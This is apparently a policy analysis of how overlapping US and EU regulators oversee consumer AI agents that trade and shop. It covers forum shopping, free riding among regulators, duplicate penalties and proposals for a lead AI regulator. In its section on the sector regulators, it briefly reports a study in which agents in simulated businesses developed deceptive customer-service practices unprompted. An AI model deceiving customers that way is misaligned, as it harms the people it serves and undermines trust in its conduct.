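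This test makes it harder for a company to choose its regulator by renting a small office in that regulator's country. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million. Google argued that the case belonged to the Irish regulator, but the French authority found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. The day after the fine, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, a change it had announced the month before.

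Ireland is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, and critics accuse it of being slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the other authorities had overruled three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases. They do this through the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority sits. For example, Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after the board intervened. In a 2023 case about Meta's data transfers, Ireland proposed no fine, but the board required one and Ireland set it at €1.2 billion.

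Ireland has also imposed more in GDPR fines than any other member state, though the board's interventions account for part of the total. The location of these companies is weak evidence of forum shopping. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook chose the city in 2008, long before the GDPR applied, and Ireland's low corporate tax was an obvious attraction. The disputes provide some evidence that a lead authority can be gentler than its peers, but weaker evidence that companies chose Ireland for that reason.

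The EU has responded by reforming how authorities handle cross-border GDPR complaints. Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, reports that the European Parliament and the Council adopted the new regulation in November 2025. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an authority that receives a cross-border complaint must pass it to the presumed lead authority within six weeks, and the European Data Protection Board can settle disputes over who leads. The lead authority will usually have 15 months to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and up to 12 more in a complex case. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains that the new rules cover only cases that begin after April 2, 2027.

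Deadlines reduce what a company gains from choosing a slow regulator but do little to stop it from choosing a lenient one, because the location of its main establishment still determines which regulator leads. A US company deploying a shopping agent could put its European headquarters in whichever country it preferred, and that country's regulator would lead as long as the people there really made the decisions about customers' data.

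### The contest over crypto

Regulators compete for whole markets as well as for single firms, and in 2026 crypto was the clearest US example. The SEC regulates crypto tokens that companies sell as investments in a common business. The CFTC regulates derivatives on many other tokens. It can also sue over fraud in the spot market, where people buy the tokens themselves, but it has no general power to license spot exchanges. The Clarity Act, which the House passed 294 to 134 in July 2025, would give the CFTC that power for many tokens. The bill stalled in the Senate, and the CFTC claimed authority over spot markets without it.

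In December 2025 the CFTC announced that spot crypto products would begin trading on futures exchanges it already regulated. Its best legal argument for authority over this trading rests on a provision covering retail commodity trades made with borrowed money, which it can regulate much like futures. The provision doesn't cover customers who pay in full and promptly receive their tokens, so a court might reject a broader claim.

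Many crypto companies have wanted the CFTC as their main regulator. It is much smaller than the SEC, with a 2024 budget of $365 million compared with about $2.1 billion. A small agency can still be strict, and in 2023 the crypto exchange Binance agreed to pay the CFTC $2.7 billion. But if the CFTC takes on a large new market without many more staff, it will probably inspect each firm less often. Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners with fewer resources tended to give softer ratings.

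Forum shopping matters for AI agents because an agent can easily substitute one product for another. If a customer asks for "something that will grow", the agent might buy a share or a token. Federal law on investment advice covers securities and derivatives, but not ordinary commodity purchases. A deployer could therefore avoid an adviser's duties by setting the agent to prefer tokens that count as commodities, and the customer might never notice.

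### What a move is worth

A simple calculation can estimate when a firm will move. Suppose a deployer is comparing two regimes over three years. Under Regime A, it would spend $5 million on compliance and face a 30% chance of a $20 million penalty. The expected penalty is $6 million, so the total expected cost is $11 million. Under Regime B, compliance costs $2 million and the chance of the same penalty is 10%, for a total of $4 million. Moving from A to B would save $7 million, or $3 million if the move itself costs $4 million in legal work, new contracts and software changes.

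Now suppose the two regulators share data, and the chance of a penalty in B rises to 30%. Regime B then costs $8 million. Moving would save only $3 million, less than the cost of the move, so the deployer stays. The table compares this change with a rule that makes compliance as expensive in B as in A.

| Change in Regime B | Compliance | Expected penalty | Total | Net result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
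| **None** | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | Gain of $3 million |
| **Better detection** | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million | Loss of $1 million |
| **Equal compliance costs** | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million | No gain or loss |
| **Both** | $5 million | $6 million | $11 million | Loss of $4 million |

Detection in B can deter the move without matching the rate in A. If *p* is the chance of a penalty in B, moving there saves 11 − (2 + 20*p*), or 9 − 20*p*, in millions of dollars. The saving falls below the $4 million cost of moving once *p* exceeds 25%. A higher penalty could also deter the move, but with detection at 10% it would have to exceed $50 million.

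The deployer pays for the move only once, while the savings continue. If it planned to stay for six years, it would save $6 million even with shared data, and would move after all. The calculation also omits the effect on customers. Compliance may cost less in B because the regulator has dropped a useless form, in which case the move harms nobody. But if the saving comes from skipping tests that would have caught an agent buying two washing machines instead of one, the move could harm customers.

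### Recasting the example agent

The example agent's deployer may be able to change regulators without relocating. Suppose a customer expects a good holiday season for shops. The agent could buy $200 of a retailer's shares or an event contract that pays out if national retail sales rise by 4%. The customer is betting on much the same thing either way, but the event contract would normally fall under the CFTC instead of the SEC, with different protections. It could also lose its entire value on the day the figures come out.

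The deployer could also try to have its product treated as software rather than advice by replacing the instruction to sell the weakest holding with a menu of rules from which the customer chooses, such as selling whatever has fallen most this month. An agent that only applies the customer's rule uses less judgment. That would help the deployer argue that it is not an investment adviser and make the product more like the software described in the CFTC staff's September letter.

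If customers really compare the rules and choose one, the product has changed and lighter regulation may be reasonable. But the deployer is still largely deciding which holdings customers sell if the app preselects a rule and 96% of them keep it. A regulator can test this by giving the old and new versions the washing machine task in 500 sample accounts. If both versions sell the same holding in 490 of them, the deployer has changed little besides the product's label.

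### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an ordinary explanation, but a regulator that sees two or three together should look more closely.

- The firm asks to move soon after a bad inspection, a subpoena or a warning, as Colonial did when it faced a downgrade.
- Its internal papers compare how intrusive the regulators are, or which of them would tolerate a particular product.
- The legal form changes, but customers see the same product and the agent makes the same choices.
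- The office that is supposed to make the decisions has nobody senior enough to change the product.
- The new regulator advertises its light touch, or would depend on the firm for a large share of its income.
- The firm's rating improves soon after the move, although its business has not.

A firm's previous regulator often has the best evidence, such as draft findings and unanswered letters, so the new regulator should ask for its files before admitting the firm. Doing so might have prevented the OCC's mistake with Vineyard Bank, which failed three years after it switched regulators. According to Rezende, an OCC official said the agency had given Vineyard a rating of 2 without knowing about some measures the bank's previous regulators had taken.

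### Which remedies work

Regulators can stop a firm from escaping a case by switching regulators. Since 2009, US bank regulators have expected ratings and corrective programs to stay in place after a bank switches. Dodd-Frank also generally bars a bank under a formal enforcement order from changing its charter, unless the regulator that issued the order accepts a plan to fix the problem. These limits take few resources to apply and do not affect ordinary switches, but an order may come too late, as it would have for Colonial. They also do not cover deployers without a charter. Regulators could partly fill this gap by asking any company seeking a license or a no-action letter to list other regulators' inquiries from the past three years.

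When regulators share data, a firm can't hide as easily by moving from one regulator to another, as the cost comparison illustrated. It is uncertain how much this helps with the SEC and the CFTC, because under their 2026 agreement each still decides whether to share its data. Detection also won't deter firms if the regulators that receive the data wait for each other to act.

Common minimum standards reduce how much firms can save on compliance by choosing their regulator, but regulators can take years to agree on them. Even then, regulators may apply the same rules differently, as Agarwal and colleagues found with state and federal examiners.

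Congress could also give regulators less reason to compete for firms by pooling bank fees and dividing them according to workload. Banks respond to fees. Rezende estimated that a typical increase in the gap between OCC and state fees would raise the share of national banks switching each year from 1.6% to 2.2%. But pooling should not leave any regulator short of money.

An anti-evasion rule lets a regulator disregard the label on a recast product. The CFTC adopted one in 2012, when it and the SEC jointly defined "swap." Under that rule, the CFTC can treat a transaction as a swap if someone willfully structured it to evade the Dodd-Frank rules. Willfulness is hard to prove, and a deployer can usually cite a business reason for a new design. The rule is most useful when a firm has written down its real reason, as Countrywide did.

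Another remedy is to let other regulators overrule the one a firm has chosen, as the European Data Protection Board can. The large increases in Ireland's fines suggest that this reduces what a firm gains by choosing a lenient lead regulator, though it makes each case take longer. The United States has no equivalent body for AI agents.

Merging regulators would remove firms' choice of regulator, but firms that benefit from the choice tend to resist. In Banking Dive's *Making sense of the ‘crazy quilt’ of financial regulators*, the consultant Karen Petrou says that attempts to merge US bank regulators fail because banks want to keep things as they are, including the opportunities that come from having both national and state charters. A merger would also remove the benefits that Rosen found in switching. Merging the bank regulators would do little about the example agent, because its deployer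 could still choose between shares and event contracts.

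## Detecting and correcting underenforcement

A firm that cannot move to a more lenient regulator may still face little enforcement, because each of its regulators can leave enforcement to the others. Underenforcement here means that shared responsibility leads to less enforcement than the law and the harm warrant. It differs from a political decision to enforce less, although outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart.

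### Why regulators leave cases to each other

A case takes up the staff time of the regulator that brings it, but it benefits every regulator that wanted the conduct stopped. If the SEC makes the example agent's deployer fix how the agent chooses holdings to sell, customers who trade event contracts are safer too, and the CFTC has done no work. Economists call this free riding. Sharing responsibility also spreads the blame for doing nothing, as in Buzbee's theory of neglected problems.

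Fear of duplication is a less obvious cause of underenforcement. Legislators, presidents and courts all dislike two agencies doing the same job, and companies complain about it. Marisam argues in *Duplicative Delegations* that agencies avoid duplication mainly by abdication, his broad term for any decision to leave authority unused so as not to duplicate another agency's work. Officials may want to please their political superiors, save money or stay on good terms with colleagues at other agencies. They may also find staff easier to manage when the agency has its own task, or worry about headlines on government waste.

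In 1978, for example, the Federal Railroad Administration dropped its proposed workplace safety standards because OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, already had similar ones. The railroad agency kept responsibility for the hazards it knew best, such as those from track and switches. In 2006 the EPA defined "pesticide" to exclude food packaging treated with pesticides, and left regulation of the packaging to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

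Both decisions look sensible, because another agency was ready to do the work. Abdication leads to underenforcement when an agency leaves the work to another without checking that the other is doing it. Marisam says abdication follows many, but not all, duplicate mandates. He gives examples rather than a count, so his evidence does not show how often violations go unpunished as a result.

Courts have limited how far one agency's authority can excuse or prevent action by another. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected OSHA's argument that it could leave the EPA to deal with a chemical that endangered hospital workers. The EPA had done little or nothing about it. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's unused authority over working conditions on a vessel did not displace OSHA's. But in 2003 an appeals court struck down an FDA rule on packaging for iron supplements, partly because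 another agency had regulated that packaging for a decade. A regulator's action is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge where the other agency has been inactive.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory can quantify free riding. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone benefits if one person does a burdensome job, but each would rather someone else did it. Suppose several regulators know that the example agent has been selling the wrong shares. Each gains 10 if anyone brings a case and nothing if nobody does, but any regulator that brings a case gains 4 less.

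A regulator with sole responsibility always acts, because it gets 6 by acting and nothing by waiting. With two or more regulators, one could act while the rest wait, but nothing in the game determines which one. If the regulators are identical and cannot communicate, the usual prediction is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each waits with the same probability, *q*. For *n* regulators, the calculation has four steps.

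1. A regulator that acts gets 10 − 4 = 6 for certain.
2. A regulator that waits gets 10 unless all *n* − 1 others also wait, so it expects 10(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).
3. A regulator is willing to choose at random only if acting and waiting are worth the same. Setting 6 equal to 10(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) gives *q*^(*n*−1) = 4/10, so *q* = (4/10)^(1/(*n*−1)).
4. Nobody acts if all *n* regulators wait. The probability of that is *q*^*n*, or (4/10)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

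| Regulators | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 0% |
| **2** | 60% | 16% |
| **3** | 37% | 25% |
| **4** | 26% | 29% |
| **8** | 12% | 35% |

As the number of regulators grows, the chance that none of them acts approaches 40%. Each regulator expects a payoff of 6 however many there are, and customers bear the loss, so the regulators have little reason to change the arrangement.

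Staff cuts can make underenforcement much worse. If each case takes up a larger share of a smaller budget, raising its cost to a regulator from 4 to 6, the chance that none of four regulators acts rises from 29% to 51%. A sole regulator would still bring the case at the higher cost.

The model assumes that all the regulators know about the violation, value a case equally, decide at the same moment and cannot make a deal, and that one case is enough. Real regulators can talk to each other and reconsider later, and an FTC lawsuit does not replace a FINRA inspection. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The model is more useful for explaining why several willing regulators may do less than one, and why it helps to settle in advance who will act.

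Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models the earlier decision of how many agencies a political authority such as Congress should assign to a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and may choose their policies or how hard they work. Redundancy can help Congress when the agencies do not share its aims. It helps less if even one agency's preferences are close to Congress's, and free riding may then make several agencies less effective than one. Congress may also not need a second agency if it can take the task away from the first.

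On this reasoning, Congress should ask whether any existing regulator already wants to police consumer agents. If the FTC does, giving another agency the same job might mainly lead the FTC to wait for that agency to act. If no regulator is interested, adding a second one with different priorities is more worthwhile.

### When a second regulator helps

The political scientist Martin Landau began his 1969 defense of duplication in government by describing an emergency landing he had been through. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the plane. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy.

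If two regulators each independently detect half of all violations, the chance that both miss a given violation is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so together they detect 75%. Three such regulators would detect about 88%, and four about 94%.

Freeman and Rossi give an example from offshore drilling, where a Coast Guard inspection might catch a safety problem that the main drilling regulator had ignored. Something similar happened at Wells Fargo, whose employees opened accounts that customers had not requested. The OCC's later review acknowledged that its lead examiner at the bank knew by January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales incentives. But the Los Angeles city attorney, whose office does not supervise banks, sued first, in May 2015. The next year, the bank paid $185 million to the CFPB, the OCC and Los Angeles.

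The regulators' detections are not independent if both rely on the same deployer's logs. Suppose the logs record only 60% of the example agent's violations, and each regulator spots five out of six of those. Each still detects half of all violations, but together they detect only 58%. Adding regulators who rely on the same logs cannot raise that above 60%.

Regulators can get closer to independence by using different sources. FINRA could start from the broker's order records, a bank regulator from transfers, and the FTC from complaints or test purchases. Employees of the deployer are another source, because they may know things that the logs don't record. The SEC and the CFTC pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million.

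The table combines Landau's argument about detection with the volunteer's dilemma, which concerns what happens after detection. It assumes two regulators that each detect half of violations and have the same payoffs as before.

| Arrangement | Violations that lead to a case |
|---|---|
| **One regulator** | 50% |
| **Two independent regulators that keep their findings secret** | 75% |
| **Two independent regulators that share findings, with nobody assigned to act** | 63% |
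| **Two independent regulators that share findings, with one assigned to act** | 75% |
| **Two regulators that find the same half in the same logs, with nobody assigned to act** | 42% |

If the regulators keep their findings secret, one that detects a violation knows there is only a 50% chance that the other has detected it too. Waiting is worth at most 5 and acting is worth 6, so it acts. Both regulators bring cases over the same quarter of all violations, which wastes effort. If they share their findings, both know of 75% of violations, but there is a 16% chance that neither acts on a given one, so they bring cases over only 63% of all violations.

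In this example, sharing information without deciding who acts reduces enforcement, and two regulators with the same source do worse than one. The example omits the main benefit of sharing, which is that regulators with different evidence can build a stronger case together. Even so, it is a good reason to name a regulator responsible for acting on each shared finding.

### Enforcement capacity in 2025 and 2026

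Most of the federal agencies with authority over the example agent became smaller or less active in these two years. The CFPB changed the most. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau had started one enforcement case since adopting new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before that. The bureau also closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases. Its staff fell by 679 people, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026.

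A new director could not easily undo all of this. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) notes that the bureau had dismissed 17 of the 34 cases under way at the end of January 2025, 16 of them with prejudice, which means it cannot bring those 16 again. The bureau has also proposed cutting its workforce by 67%. Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, reports that a federal judge put mass layoffs on hold in July until the Senate confirms a permanent director.

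The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to a Reuters review. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that this was 22% fewer than the year before. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that actions against public companies fell 71%. Civil penalties made up $343 million of the $1.095 billion in relief ordered in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026).

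The SEC stresses that the number of cases is an incomplete measure of enforcement. This is true because one case against a large fraud can protect more people than 20 cases over late paperwork. But an agency that rejects case counts should publish a better measure, such as how much money customers lost and recovered.

The CFTC was shrinking while it sought authority over more of the crypto market. NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) reports that the agency had 21% fewer staff at the end of 2025 than its average for the previous ten years. It brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions that year than its annual average over the same period. The FTC planned a smaller staff reduction. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he intended to cut staff from about 1,315 at the start of the fiscal year to about 1,100.

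These declines mostly reflect the policy of new leaders, so they do not measure free riding. The CFPB, for instance, says it is reducing burdens on companies and respecting the limits of its authority. But shared responsibility can worsen the effect of such cuts, because each agency may be counting on others that have also shrunk.

US regulators have mostly acted on what companies say about AI rather than on what AI agents do. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software for handling sales calls, over its promises about earnings and refunds. No US regulator appears to have announced a case over a mistaken trade or purchase by a consumer's AI agent. The closest is the FTC's investigation of AI developers.

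Companies have been quicker than regulators to sue over shopping agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its agent from shopping through customers' Amazon accounts. The lack of a similar case from a regulator is weak evidence of underenforcement so far, because Robinhood's customers could not connect agents until May 2026 and a typical SEC investigation takes about two years.

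### State attorneys general as a backstop

State attorneys general can sometimes take over when a federal agency withdraws. Every state has a consumer protection law, and Dodd-Frank also lets state attorneys general enforce its ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices against many financial companies. In December 2024 the CFPB sued three large banks and the operator of the payment network Zelle, alleging that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million to fraud. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator that August but did not sue the banks.

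States have also taken enforcement action over automated decisions and trading apps. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over its use of AI to assess borrowers. In 2020 the state's securities regulator accused Robinhood of making trading resemble a game, and in 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle that and another matter.

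A state can plan to act as a backstop only if it knows where federal agencies are no longer active. The CFPB has said it will give low priority to supervising institutions over which states have and use "ample authority", but GAO found that the bureau had neither defined the term nor identified the institutions. A state and the CFPB might each assume that the other is supervising a payment company. The bureau has also stopped taking part in multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states, so state and federal regulators have fewer chances to discover the mistake.

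States are an uneven substitute even with better information. Some attorneys general have large consumer protection offices and others have only a few lawyers, and a state usually recovers money only for its own residents. Federal law also limits what states can do about national banks. States also face the volunteer's dilemma among themselves. With 50 identical states and the payoffs used earlier, the chance that nobody acts would be 39%. States reduce the problem by investigating together, since ten states that split a cost of 4 each bear 0.4.

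### Several penalties for one act

Regulators can also overenforce, penalizing a firm more than once for the same act until the total is out of proportion. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC $710 million, against overlapping groups of financial firms that had failed to keep business messages sent on employees' personal phones. Each agency was enforcing its own recordkeeping rule, but much of the conduct was the same.

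The US Constitution offers companies little protection from repeated penalties for the same conduct. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge three bankers whom the OCC had already penalized, because the OCC's penalties were civil. US firms mostly depend on regulators being willing to take each other's penalties into account.

EU law gives firms more protection. The leading ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022), concerned Belgium's main postal company, whose bulk-mail discounts treated senders differently from firms that combined several senders' mail. In July 2011 the postal regulator fined the company €2.3 million for discrimination. In December 2012 the competition authority, after taking that fine into account, fined it about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts.

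A Brussels court annulled the postal fine in 2016 because the discounts were not discriminatory. Bpost argued that it could not then be punished for the same discounts under another law. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for an offense after a final acquittal or conviction. This ban can cover administrative fines if they are severe enough to count as criminal.

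The Court held that two cases concern the same offense if the facts are identical, meaning that they involve the same offender and are inextricably linked in time and space. Merely similar facts do not count. It does not matter that the two laws protect different interests. But a second case over identical facts can still be lawful if the two laws have distinct, complementary aims and the authorities meet several conditions:

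- Clear and precise rules make it possible to predict which conduct could lead to two cases, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities coordinate sufficiently and act close together in time.
- The penalties together match the seriousness of the offenses.

The Court thought the 17 months between the two Belgian decisions were close enough, given how complex competition cases are. It also said that a second fine is not disproportionate merely because it is larger than the first. It left the Brussels court to decide whether the authorities had coordinated.

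Suppose a shopping agent in the EU uses customers' purchase histories without permission to steer them toward expensive goods. A data protection authority fines the deployer €3 million. A consumer authority thinks the total fine should be €5 million, so it might add €2 million for the misleading recommendations. If the consumer authority waits for the data protection case to end before starting its own, it weakens its legal position, because the two cases may no longer be close in time. It should therefore open its case early and tell the other authority.

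The rule for authorities in different countries depends more on where the harm occurred. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) summarizes a ruling on two German sugar producers. Under the ruling, Austria's competition authority could pursue them over a telephone call that a German decision had already mentioned, as long as that decision had not dealt with the effects in Austria.

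### What to measure

Fewer cases may mean that firms are behaving better, so regulators need measures that track individual problems as they pass between agencies. The example agent's regulators could begin with three such measures.

| Measure | How to count it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Referrals** | The share that the receiving regulator accepts or refuses in writing within ten working days | Many referrals with no answer |
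| **Time to first action** | Days from the first complaint to any regulator until one demands records, issues an order or sues | A longer wait when more regulators have authority |
| **Cases closed because another regulator had them** | The share that the other regulator is actually working on 90 days later | Cases that nobody is working on |

The third measure tests directly for harmful abdication. Suppose the regulators close 60 cases in a year on the grounds that another regulator has them. Ninety days later, the other regulator is working on 33, has turned down 12 and has never heard of 15. Nobody is handling 27 of the 60 cases, or 45%. Each agency's own records would show only that it had closed some cases for an apparently good reason.

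Regulators can also estimate how many violations they have all missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose FINRA finds 40 violations by the agent in a month, the FTC finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. FINRA found 12 of the FTC's 30, or 40%, so its 40 violations are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 100. The two lists contain 58 different violations, so the agencies missed about 42.

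This method also requires the two agencies to detect violations independently. If both had worked from the deployer's logs, they might have found 24 violations in common. The estimated total would then fall to 50, and the agencies would seem to have missed only four. A large overlap between two lists is therefore reassuring only if the lists come from different sources.

### Deadlines and a named backstop

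The simplest remedy is a rule for closing cases. Before a regulator closes a case because another agency is handling it, the regulator should name that agency and get its written confirmation. Agencies may lack even basic procedures of this kind. Freeman and Rossi cite a GAO review of Dodd-Frank that found seven of nine financial regulators had no written policy on coordinating their rules.

A named backstop is a regulator that must take up the case if no other has acted by a deadline. In the volunteer's dilemma, this removes the risk that nobody acts. The backstop knows that no one comes after it, so it faces the same choice as a sole regulator and brings the case. The other regulators know this and may leave everything to the backstop. It therefore needs a budget for the extra work and power over the firm that can stop the harm.

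Another regulator can have reason to act before the deadline if waiting makes the case less valuable. Suppose losses mount in the meantime, so that a late case is worth 5 to each regulator instead of 10. Another regulator gets 6 by acting now and 5 by leaving the case to the backstop, so it acts. If a late case is still worth 8, that regulator waits. A short deadline therefore protects customers sooner but gives other regulators more reason to leave the case to the backstop.

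Deadlines are hard to enforce against the government. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), federal courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement case. A regulator that ignores a deadline in an agreement may face no consequence except criticism, and only if somebody makes the delay public.

Congress could let others enforce the rules when federal regulators miss a deadline to act. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a private citizen can generally sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. A similar law for AI agents could let state attorneys general enforce the relevant federal rules after notifying the federal regulators. A federal case brought in time would block the state's, which would also limit duplicate penalties. A regulator might file a weak case just to keep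 the states out, so the law should let a court decide whether the federal case is serious.

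## Choosing which regulator should lead

A backstop with a deadline works only if someone has designated it, and an AI agent's regulators also need to know which of them acts first in ordinary cases. A lead regulator acts first, or speaks for the others, on a matter they share, and can do so without taking over their powers. The main candidates are the current sector regulators, a single existing agency, a pair of bodies with one overseeing models and the other their uses, a new AI agency, and an industry body under government supervision.

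### Keeping the sector regulators

The simplest arrangement leaves each regulator with the part of an agent's activity it already oversees. The four UK regulators and FINRA take this view, saying that existing rules cover agents. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the FTC said much the same in a March 2026 policy statement. Most of this work needs no new law, and the regulators know their markets. A FINRA examiner, for example, can already tell an unusual share order from a normal one.

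Reed and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on this arrangement alone. They point out that a sector regulator does not supervise some companies, and they argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk. For example, an inspector who reviews last quarter's trades cannot undo 10,000 sales that an agent made in one morning.

Forkast also cites a May 2026 New York University study in which agents in simulated businesses developed deceptive customer service practices without human instruction. The study is better evidence that regulators need to see the agents' records than that they need a new statute, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

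### Giving the FTC the lead

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would make the FTC the main regulator of consumer agents. Warner released the bill as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and had not formally introduced it by July 1, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), although The Regulatory Review describes it as introduced. Warner's office (2026) says the FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents. The FTC could certify independent bodies to vet products instead of vetting every one itself, according to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers*.

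The bill would also require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers to let in outside agents that their customers choose. If a customer used the platform's own agent, that agent would owe the customer a duty of care, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. Agents would need the customer's permission, which the customer could limit or withdraw, and would have to keep records of their actions.

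A separate House bill from March would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for the models themselves. BillSponsor's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists training data and a model's known limitations among the required disclosures. If Congress passed both bills, the FTC would have some authority over the developer as well as the agent.

The FTC is a natural choice to oversee agents that shop but an awkward one for agents that trade or bank, because it has no authority over banks and no examiners who visit brokers. Warner's access rule also might not cover brokers. Robinhood, for example, had about 27 million customers at the end of 2025, well below the rule's threshold.

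### Separating models from their uses

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have one office oversee the most advanced models and leave most uses of those models to other regulators. According to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security.

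The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, puts the civil penalty at up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), the bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which did not directly cover most deployers. That draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing unit, which now gets $15 million. Representative Trahan's office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) adds that the center could have paid technical experts above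 the normal federal pay scale.

Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would run it. For the example agent, the bigger weakness is that the bill is about catastrophic risk. A model that sells a customer's steady shares by mistake does not pose such a risk, so Commerce would have no reason to suspend it. The office would be useful to FINRA mainly if it also tested models for ordinary financial errors and shared the results.

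### Creating an AI agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create a new agency to license powerful models. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa discusses a dedicated regulator in *The Artificial Intelligence Commission*, a forthcoming article that Gardhouse and colleagues cite. Such a regulator could follow the example agent through every step of a task, and employ both people who understand models and people who understand markets.

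But Congress would have to create and fund a new regulator, and decide which powers to take from the existing ones. If the SEC kept its authority over shares and the FTC kept its authority over deception, the example agent would have nine regulators instead of the eight listed earlier.

Governments have seldom given enforcement powers to the bodies they create specifically for AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Of these, 31 were set up specifically for AI, and only four have enforcement powers. Two are in the United Arab Emirates, one is the EU's AI Office, and the fourth is a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

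### An industry body on FINRA's pattern

By 2026 Altman was praising a different plan, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed on July 14. It would create a standards body modeled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the industry would pay, independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk also praised the plan.

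The same report describes a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop inside the Trump administration. The new body would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. AI companies had reason to want more predictable oversight, because in June US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another model at the government's request.

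The federal version of a standards body for frontier AI stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information that the three companies would go ahead with their own body without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided.

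Without oversight, this body would lack the features that make FINRA effective: brokers that serve the public cannot opt out of FINRA, and the SEC can overturn its penalties. Because membership would be voluntary, a developer could leave the first time it disliked a result.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but argues they cannot replace public oversight. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares developers that pay their own evaluators to companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Its three contributors would let industry fund shared testing equipment, but the money for writing standards would come entirely from outside the industry. They think a FINRA-style body that reports to the SEC could still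 be reasonable.

They also point out that FINRA protects its independence by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority. The site is minor, so anyone relying on this claim should check the SEC's filings.

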